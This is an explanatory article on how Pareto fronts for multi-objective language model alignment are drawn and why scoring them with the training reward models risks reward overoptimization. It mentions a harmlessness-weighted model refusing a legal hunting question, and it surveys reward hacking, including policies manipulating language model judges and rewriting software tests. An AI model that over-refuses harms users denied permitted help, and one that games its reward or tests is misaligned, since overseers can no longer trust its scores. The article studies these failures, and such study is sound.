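# Reward overoptimization in reported Pareto fronts for multi-objective language model alignment

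## What is a Pareto front of language models, and how is one drawn?

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model toward several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, when progress on one goal can reduce performance on another. Different users want different trade-offs, so the result is usually a range of models or one adjustable model. Researchers compare methods by plotting the scores, with one axis for each goal and one point for each model or setting. The Pareto front is the set of points where no score can rise without another falling, and a method counts as better if its front lies further out. The scores usually come from reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answers people prefer.

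A single prompt can show the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked one adjustable model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" at three settings. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With equal weights, it gave much the same list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologized and declined to answer.

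Hunting is legal in many places, so it is debatable whether the refusal is the least harmful answer, and many people would pick the middle one. Training still requires a number for every answer, which the reward model supplies.

### From comparisons to a score

Much of the data behind these reward models comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which is treated as the worse of the two. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The labels are noisy, since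 Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

A reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises this to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log P over the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the response the crowdworker preferred leads by one point, and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

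The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Two reward models can also have quite different ranges, so a 2 for helpfulness is not comparable to a 2 for harmlessness. The two models can also rank the same answers very differently. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

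### From a score to a policy

The model under training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions (here, words). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Nothing in that loop keeps the policy close to ordinary text. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reward optimization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the standard objective as the average of

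r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy π itself produces. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, and β is the KL coefficient. The penalty keeps the responses varied and guards against reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, if one response scores a point higher than another, it becomes about 2.7 times more likely relative to the other than it was before. With β = 0.2, the value Lee and colleagues used, the factor is about 148. Bai and colleagues used a much smaller coefficient, 0.001. Their KL divergences were typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than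 a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

### Dominance and the weighted sum

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of when one policy is better than another under two reward models. A policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. It is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the scores of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. This definition leaves many pairs of policies unranked. For example, if one policy scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 and 1, neither dominates.

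A weight vector settles such cases. It is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and it replaces the single reward in the objective with a weighted sum:

w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Setting the weights to (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives the two endpoints of the front. If both weights are positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. As Lee and colleagues note, the guarantee is weaker at the endpoints, because it might be possible to improve the objective with zero weight without lowering the other, and the sum would not change.

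Weighted sums of objectives can miss part of the Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the full front from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some set of weights. Policies where the front dents inward are Pareto optimal, but no set of weights selects them. In theory, this problem mostly goes away for language models because they choose words at random from a distribution, and *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that the two sets coincide once policies may be random. Tossing a coin between two policies yields the average of their scores, which fills in the dent.

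### Drawing the front

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe for two objectives in full, as follows.

1. Choose eleven weight vectors: (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9), and so on up to (1, 0).
2. Obtain a policy for each weight vector, by whatever method is under test.
3. Have every policy respond to the same set of test prompts. Lee and colleagues used a BeaverTails test set of about 3,000 prompts (BeaverTails is a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels) and capped each response at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.
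4. Score every response with both reward models, then average each reward model's scores over the prompts. Each policy now has two numbers.
5. Plot the eleven points and remove any that another point dominates.

Many plots include the dominated points and join all eleven points with a line. Including them can be informative. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues found that many of the points were dominated, because the reward models for summary quality and faithfulness scored responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off between the two.

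If one reward model's scores spread over ten points and the other's over two, equal weights give the first most of the influence. To correct for this, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training data, while Gupta and colleagues rescale each to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The plot doesn't show the KL penalty, so two neighbouring points may represent policies that have moved very different distances from the reference policy.

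Zhou and colleagues call the result an empirical front. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front, since a better starting model, better data or better training settings might push every point outward. A plot can therefore show that one method's points beat another's on these scores, but not that either method has reached the true front.

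### Hypervolume by hand

Two fronts often cross, and then the eye is a poor judge. Many papers add a single number, the hypervolume, which with two objectives is just an area. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it through boxes: draw a box between each point and a fixed reference point, and measure the region that the boxes cover together. (Their version assumes that low values are good. For rewards, the reference point sits at the lower left and the boxes extend up and to the right.)

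Take four policies with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 5), (3, 4), (5, 1) and (2, 3), and put the reference point at (0, 0). The policy at (3, 4) dominates the one at (2, 3), which leaves a front of three points. Adding up the three boxes would give 5 + 12 + 5 = 22, but the boxes overlap, so it is easier to cut the region into vertical slices:

- Helpfulness from 0 to 1: the tallest box reaches 5, so the area is 1 × 5 = 5.
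- Helpfulness from 1 to 3: the tallest remaining box reaches 4, so the area is 2 × 4 = 8.
- Helpfulness from 3 to 5: only the last box remains, with height 1, so the area is 2 × 1 = 2.

The hypervolume is 15. The dominated policy would add nothing, because its box lies inside the box of the point at (3, 4). Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) raises the total to 26 with the same policies, so a hypervolume means little without its reference point. For each objective, Lee and colleagues set the reference point a tenth of the range below the lowest score that any method reached. With that reference point, their method reached a hypervolume of 10.59 on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 8.79 for an older method, Rewarded Soups. Some papers, such as that of Rame and colleagues, instead report the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower number is better.

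### Where the eleven policies come from

The methods differ mainly in how they carry out the second step of the recipe. The most direct, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), fully trains a separate model on the weighted sum for each weight vector. Eleven runs took Lee and colleagues 101.94 GPU hours, compared with 8.95 for their single adjustable model.

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains only one expert per objective and then averages the experts' parameters in proportion to the weights. For weights of (0.3, 0.7), each parameter of the new model is 0.3 times the first expert's value plus 0.7 times the second's. Averaging works here because the experts start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough to it, but it does not work for two unrelated networks.

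In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against merging models that were each trained on a single reward, and instead train each model on a mixture of the rewards before merging. Their toy example has two reward functions over a pair of numbers, and the best solution when the rewards are weighted equally is (2, −0.6). Averaging the two single-reward optima gives (2, 0), while averaging the optima for a 40/60 and a 60/40 mixture gives about (2, −0.58).

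*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the experts' predictions one token at a time without changing their parameters. MOD raises each expert's probability for a candidate token to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose the helpful expert gives "Some" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the harmless expert gives them 0.05 and 0.8. With both weights at 0.5, the products are about 0.17 for "Some" and 0.28 for "Sorry", so the response begins with "Sorry".

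The remaining methods train one model that takes the desired trade-off as an input:

- Rewards-in-Context, from Yang and colleagues, scores the training responses with the reward models, writes those scores into the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce responses that match. At use time a formula converts the weights into target scores. With two objectives, the version they adopt requests the maximum for any objective with a weight of at least one half.
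- Panacea, from Zhong and colleagues, puts the weight vector inside the network, as scaling factors (singular values) in the small adapter matrices that fine-tuning adds to each layer. Training draws a fresh random weight vector for each batch, so one set of adapters learns the whole range.
- MO-ODPO, from Gupta and colleagues, states the weights at the top of the prompt and samples two responses. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one in a direct preference optimization (DPO) update, which raises its probability relative to the other's.
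- MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues, also states the weights in the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains on the weighted sum with PPO. During training it shifts its sampling toward the weight vectors on which the current policy does worst.

All of these methods produce the same kind of plot, with reward model scores on its axes. Lee and colleagues explicitly use the reward model that scores an objective as their working definition of that objective. Their "harmlessness" axis shows the score that one fairly small model, trained on the comparisons of Bai and colleagues, gives to responses. Shi and colleagues warn that higher rewards alone do not fully justify a new method, because of overoptimization, and they print sample responses alongside their fronts. Someone choosing between two models cares about how they behave, but in many comparisons the reward models on the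 axes also guided the training. When such a front moves outward, the answers may have become more helpful and less harmful, or the policies may only have become better at raising those particular scores.

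## Which reward models score the published fronts?

Researchers have scored fronts with the same reward models used to train the policies since at least Rewarded Soups in 2023, when Rame and colleagues optimized each reward on training samples and then plotted it on test samples. Most later authors have done the same, and some also include a few sample responses or win rates from a language model judge.

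One paper can contain several fronts with different scorers, so the table below lists each front separately. It includes two further methods. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, learns directly from the comparisons for one objective and uses a reward model for the other to set how large a lead the preferred response should have. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaM, which trains five policies at once, as separate output heads on a shared network, to maximize the hypervolume they cover together.

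| Method and task | Date | Training reward models | Scorers on the plotted axes | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, Rame and colleagues: summaries | 2023 | GPT-2 summary model; BART faithfulness detector | Same | Perplexity and a news-quality classifier, for news only |
| Rewarded Soups: assistant chat | 2023 | Four answer-quality models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project | Same | Each expert's score on reward models that trained the other experts |
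| Rewarded Soups: image captions | 2023 | BLEU1 and ROUGE, formulas for word overlap with human captions | Same | Other caption metrics |
| MODPO, Zhou and colleagues: safety, synthetic labels | 2023 | Models learned from labels that the BeaverTails reward and cost models produced | BeaverTails reward and cost models | KL divergence |
| MODPO: safety, human labels | 2023 | Models learned from human comparisons | Win rates from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Sample responses |
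| MODPO: long-form answers | 2023 | Models for relevance, factuality, completeness and overall preference | Same | KL divergence; sample responses |
| Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues: assistant chat | Feb 2024 | GPT-2-large helpful and harmless models; humour classifier | Same | None in the main comparison |
| Rewards-in-Context: Reddit summaries | Feb 2024 | Two summary-preference models; BART faithfulness detector | Same | None in the main comparison |
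| HaM, Mukherjee and colleagues: chat and summaries | Dec 2024 | GPT-2-large helpful and harmless models; humour classifier; GPT-2 summary model; BART detector | Same | Sample responses |
| MO-ODPO, Gupta and colleagues: chat and summaries | 2025 | PaLM 2 models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality; an entailment model | Same | Win rates from a language model judge |
| MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues: chat and summaries | Oct 2026 | One reward model per objective | Same | Sample responses |

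Only two fronts here, both from Zhou and colleagues, are plotted with different scorers from the ones the policies were trained to maximize. In the synthetic experiment, they used two models released by the BeaverTails team as the gold standard, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They relabelled 10,000 comparisons with these gold models, trained policies on the new labels, and scored the results with the same gold models. The policies never maximize the gold scores directly, so if one exploits a quirk in its own learned proxy, that should show up in the gold score. This experiment doesn't test whether the gold models agree with people.

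In the human-label experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and an older model, GPT-3.5, to judge helpfulness. They couldn't use GPT-4 for both because rating the helpfulness of answers to harmful prompts violated its content policy.

Some of the further checks are quite weak. Rame and colleagues measured the perplexity of summaries from their merged models and found values between those of the two experts. Lower perplexity means that a language model can predict the text more easily. This result is good evidence that merging does no extra damage to fluency, but both experts could already have been less fluent than the reference policy.

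Sample responses can show things that an average score hides. When asked about ways to kill a person, the HaM head that favours helpfulness produced a barely coherent sentence about a pill, and Mukherjee and colleagues annotate the response as answering the question.

### Other ways the scorer shapes the plot

A reward model can influence the plotted points even when no algorithm maximizes it directly. Rewards-in-Context has no reinforcement learning step, but it may still be exposed to overoptimization because its reward models label the training responses and filter the new responses that the policy generates. The filter discards a response if it falls below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective. The same models then score the test responses.

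In MAESTRO the reward models also help decide which weight vectors the policy practises on.

Selection can also happen after training. Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of a pass through the training data and plotted only the results that were on a front. This makes the plots easier to read, but it also means that they used the reported scores to choose which checkpoints readers see. They did this even with scores from the gold models, which stand in for the truth. When many checkpoints have noisy scores, some will land on the front by luck.

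The HaM plots are complicated in a different way because Mukherjee and colleagues group 200 prompts into clusters and plot one point for each combination of policy and cluster. Almost any policy would probably score well for harmlessness on a cluster of cooking questions, but not on a cluster of questions about weapons. Part of the spread along a HaM front may therefore come from differences between prompts, so its shape is hard to compare with that of a front with one point per policy.

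### Held-out prompts, scorers and preferences

An evaluation can hold out prompts, reward models or preference data, and these guard against different problems.

Testing a policy on new prompts shows whether what it learned generalizes beyond its training prompts. Yang and colleagues use 2,000 test prompts, and Gupta and colleagues use validation prompts. But a reward model's errors also generalize to new prompts. For example, if a harmlessness model adds a point to any response that opens with an apology, a policy that has learned to apologize will get that point on the test prompts too, and the front will move outward as it did in training.

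A held-out reward model, one not used to train or select the policy, can detect this overoptimization. If it doesn't also reward apologies, the extra point disappears.

Held-out preference data are comparisons that the reward model didn't see in training. They show how often it agrees with people on new pairs of responses, and they could also be used to train a second reward model. High agreement is reassuring, but the pairs normally come from a model that hasn't yet been optimized against the reward model being tested. In BeaverTails, the responses came from a reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca model, which is also the reference policy for Zhou and colleagues. Accuracy on those pairs would measure how well the reward model judges responses from the start of policy training, before optimization changes them.

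For most of the fronts in the table, only the prompts are held out. Even the prompts may not be held out for HaM, because Mukherjee and colleagues describe their 200 prompts only as a subset and don't say whether training used them.

The synthetic MODPO experiment is unusual because its gold models had trained on the complete BeaverTails data, including the prompts used to test the policies. Those prompts came from a test split of about 500 comparisons (5% of 10,000) and were new to the policies. The overlap doesn't matter if the gold models are the truth by definition, but it would matter if the axes were read as human judgement.

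### A small set of scorers

Many of the fronts rest on the same few downloadable models. Yang and colleagues took six text reward models from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, and three of the six had already appeared in Rewarded Soups. Mukherjee and colleagues then reused five of the six. The axis labels changed along the way:

| Scorer | Label in Rewarded Soups | Label in Rewards-in-Context | Label in HaM |
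|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large harmless model | not used | Harmless | Harmless |
| GPT-2-large helpful model | not used | Helpful | Helpful |
| Humour classifier | not used | Humour | Humour |
| GPT-2 summary model | Completeness | Human preference | Faithfulness |
| BART faithfulness detector | Factuality | Faithfulness | Hallucination |
| DeBERTa answer-quality model | Adequacy of chat answers | Human preference for summaries | not used |

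The most striking case of inconsistent labeling is the GPT-2 summary model, whose score is called completeness in one paper, general preference in another and faithfulness in a third. A summary can be complete without being faithful, so at most one of these labels can be fully accurate. Each axis plots the score this model assigns, and the label is a guess about what that score measures.

GPT-2-large is also fairly small and old, with about 770 million parameters, while Yang and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion. A small model can still score responses reasonably well, and running it on thousands of them takes little compute. But if it makes systematic errors, they affect every paper that uses it, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

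Papers also rely on rankings from earlier papers. Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context, but not with Rewarded Soups, MORLHF or MODPO, because Rewards-in-Context had already outperformed those three. That earlier result came from fronts scored with the reward models used in training. A different scorer might have ranked another of the four methods first, and HaM would then have been compared with that one.

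The two most recent papers in the table only partly break with this pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained their own reward models from PaLM 2, a Google language model, instead of using the GPT-2 ones. But they trained their helpfulness and harmlessness models on the Anthropic comparisons of Bai and colleagues. The small harmlessness model in MAESTRO was also trained on those comparisons.

### How independent is a second scorer?

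Replacing the scorer helps only as far as the new one makes different mistakes. A simple way to think about this is to split a reward model's score into three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + own error

Reward models trained on the same comparisons share the errors in those comparisons. For example, if the crowdworkers tended to prefer confident answers, all of these models will too. Each model also has its own error, which comes from its architecture, size and random starting point. A policy that maximizes the score will raise whichever parts of the score are easiest to raise.

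Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a new method raises its policies' scores on the training reward model by 1 point. Of that gain, 0.4 points come from better quality, 0.3 from errors the model shares with others trained on the same comparisons, and 0.3 from errors specific to that model. The gain would still be 1 point on new prompts scored by the same model, but 0.7 with a different model trained on the same comparisons and 0.4 with a scorer whose errors are unrelated. Real errors are harder to separate. Two reward models trained on different comparisons may still share errors because they started from the same pretrained network.

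This suggests a rough grading:

1. The training reward model on new prompts, which removes none of its error.
2. Another model that learned from the same comparisons. This should remove much of the own error but keeps the shared error.
3. A model that learned from different comparisons by different people, which should remove some of the shared error as well.
4. A different source of judgement, such as a language model judge, human raters or a direct measurement. Judges and raters have biases of their own, and some of these may overlap with the reward model's.

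New versions of an existing reward model are easy to misplace because the grade depends on how much the training data overlap, regardless of the model's name or size. If a later version of the BeaverTails reward and cost models were trained on an enlarged set of the same comparisons, it would belong in the second grade, or slightly above it if most of the comparisons were new.

Even closely related reward models can disagree substantially, so a second score is still useful. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between two versions of a DeBERTa reward model on the Anthropic data. At that correlation, a linear fit on one version's scores would explain only about 36% of the variance in the other's.

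Some papers could have run a stronger check with the reward models they already had. Yang and colleagues describe their two summary-preference models as coming from different datasets, which would put them in the third grade. They used each model both to train a set of policies and to score that set for the plot. Scoring each set with the other model would have given it a held-out scorer and taken a few thousand extra evaluations.

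Rame and colleagues did plot something like this for image generation, using two reward models that both rate how attractive an image is. One had learned from 250,000 images and the other from 3,500. Training on the larger-data model also raised the smaller-data model's score, but training on the smaller-data model gave poor scores on the larger-data one.

A scorer can also be more independent of one method than of another on the same plot. In the long-form answer experiment, one axis is a preference model's score. MORLHF maximizes that score directly, while MODPO learns from the underlying human comparisons without using the model, so the scorer is partly independent of MODPO. MODPO still outperformed MORLHF on this axis, which is more convincing than a win in an ordinary comparison on training rewards.

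### The case for scoring with the training rewards

Authors have sensible reasons for this practice. Zhou and colleagues reused the training reward models for long-form answers because judging with GPT models was costly and the task had no ground-truth reward. Shared scorers also make it easier to compare new methods with old ones. The risk of overoptimization may be modest if the policies stay close to where they started. Gupta and colleagues report no significant reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors) at their chosen KL coefficient of 0.01.

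More importantly, many of these papers compare how well different optimization methods trade off the same reward functions. The training rewards are the right scorers for that comparison, and a held-out reward model would only add noise.

Rame and colleagues, for instance, tested whether merging two experts could match MORLHF, which requires more compute. On news summaries, the area between the front and an ideal point was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for MORLHF, where lower is better. On Reddit summaries, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for MORLHF. Their claim concerned these particular rewards, and the two approaches raised them about equally well.

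A front on the training rewards can also support claims about compute. In the helpful assistant experiment, Rewards-in-Context needed 153 GPU hours and MORLHF needed 1,477 for five weight vectors, yet Rewards-in-Context reached a better front on the rewards both used. Such a front can also show that one adjustable model covers the same range as many separate ones, or that its scores change smoothly as the user changes the weights.

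Sometimes the reward is the goal itself, so there is no proxy to exploit. In an image experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded compressibility, measured by JPEG file size, so a policy that makes smaller files has met the goal. The other axis was scored by a learned model of beauty, and a higher score there may come from exploiting the model rather than from making more beautiful images.

A front scored with the training rewards can't establish that one method's answers are more helpful or less harmful than another's unless the reward model's errors are small, or at least favour every method equally. It's doubtful that they favour every method equally, because methods differ in how strongly they optimize the reward. A policy that has moved further from the reference policy has had more opportunity to exploit the errors. Zhou and colleagues plot KL divergence against each reward for MODPO and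 MORLHF, which shows this distance.

Best-of-n draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It beat every other method by a wide margin on long-form answers, but the same reward models chose the responses and scored the front, so Zhou and colleagues called it an unfair oracle and moved it to an appendix. They kept it in the main comparison for the synthetic safety experiment, where a learned model chose the responses and the gold models scored them.

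This seems right to me as a rule, but I see little reason to limit it to best-of-n. MORLHF with PPO also searches for responses that the scoring models score highly, but it does so during training.

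## Why can a reward model's score rise while quality falls?

This problem can occur even with one objective and one reward model. Suppose a developer draws 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest helpfulness score. Each score is the response's true helpfulness plus some error. The chosen response is probably more helpful than average, but its error is probably higher than average too, because a positive error raises the score. The score therefore overstates how helpful the chosen response is.

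Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of this effect for a simple case. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then on average

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Researchers call this the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The effect exaggerates progress, but quality still rises by the same fraction of each increase in score, however high the score goes, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

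### Responses unlike the training data

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimization pushes policies toward kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues call this the extremal Goodhart effect. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but lengthening an already very long answer might not improve it.

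A score can also mislead on responses similar to the training data. Careful answers may contain more citations, so a reward model could learn to score citations highly. Adding citations to a careless answer would then raise its score without making it more careful. This is the causal Goodhart effect, which Gao and colleagues expect to look much like the regressional Goodhart effect in their data.

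Their fourth type is adversarial, where the policy manipulates the proxy. In 2022 they considered their models too weak to do this. In 2026 Wang and colleagues listed manipulating language model judges and rewriting software tests as typical patterns.

### Rare responses with huge errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Formally, P(X > x) · e^(sx) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

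Their proof works by making very high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, which is a heavy-tailed distribution, and a new policy raises that chance to 1/t. At t = 100, 1% of responses score above 100, which adds at least a point to the average score, and the KL divergence is only about 0.08. At t = 10,000, only 0.01% of responses need to score above t to raise the average by at least a point, and the KL divergence drops to about 0.002. If the reference chance were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.0 at t = 10,000.

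When the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If the high scores come from error, its responses are no better than the reference policy's. But Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found little to exploit, since a policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the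 search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO (usually with no KL penalty), and scored the results with the gold model.

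The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's score to zero.

- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)
- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first and b how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The authors chose the formulas because they fit the data, and they say the first formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000 well.

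The peak follows from setting the slope to zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the gold score is highest at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and its value there is b times d. Take a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are illustrative numbers and not measurements:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 9.0 | 80 | 1.1 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

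Doubling d from its value at the peak loses 39% of the peak gain, whatever the values of a and b. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and doubling d from there loses the entire gain.

This doesn't make best-of-n more dangerous, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to reach the same proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. The KL plots that Zhou and colleagues drew for MODPO and MORLHF therefore show how far each policy moved, but not how much it exploited its reward model.

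Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general rule.

Like the synthetic MODPO experiment, this one doesn't test whether the gold model agrees with people. A gold model can also be exploited. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model as the true reward in *Correlated Proxies*, but chose not to train a language model on it because enough optimization could hack it.

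### Why did the gold score fall?

Kwa and colleagues proved that errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality don't cause it to decline, and they found light-tailed scores in open reward models. Yet Gao and colleagues saw a decline with OpenAI's reward models. Those models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality.

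One of their toy examples shows how this could happen. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2. For all other responses, the score is exactly right. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model isn't biased toward bad responses. Even so, if a developer keeps only responses that score at least 1, their average quality is 0.74, and raising the cutoff to 3 lowers it to 0.34. Excellent responses are rare, so a score of 3 nearly always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error.

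The example shows that quality can fall just because the reward model is less reliable on some responses than on others, even without extreme errors or a systematic preference for bad responses. Real reward models may not have this particular pattern.

### Correlated proxies

An overoptimized policy can still be better than the one it started from, as at d = 9 in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for a worse outcome. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the outputs of a base policy (here, the reference policy). Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the table, that happens only beyond d = 12.2.

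The definition allows a proxy to be badly wrong on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which is where optimization tends to lead. It also yields a guarantee. With both rewards in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy score has risen by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.67, so the policy might be better or worse than before.

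KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, while χ² averages the ratio itself, minus one. A response that becomes 1,000 times more likely counts for about 7 in KL divergence and 999 in χ², so χ² penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses far more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that produced extreme responses 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.08, but its χ² would be about 100.

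### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO, the method that MO-ODPO builds on, is also vulnerable to reward errors, even though it can train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It relies on inverting the formula for the best policy under a given reward, which shows that any policy implies a reward of β · log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO fits this implied reward to the comparisons, so errors in the implied reward are also errors in the policy.

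In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weak KL constraints, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

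The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the claim that win rates rise and then fall more strongly than they support the exact curve. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to too few constraints in the training problem. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in each pair, so it leaves the model's other possible responses largely unconstrained.

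### Why test accuracy is a rough guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the preferred response on held-out pairs. To test whether this accuracy predicts the loss in quality, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the others as proxies. For each pair, they measured how much of the gain from training on the gold model they could get by training on the proxy instead.

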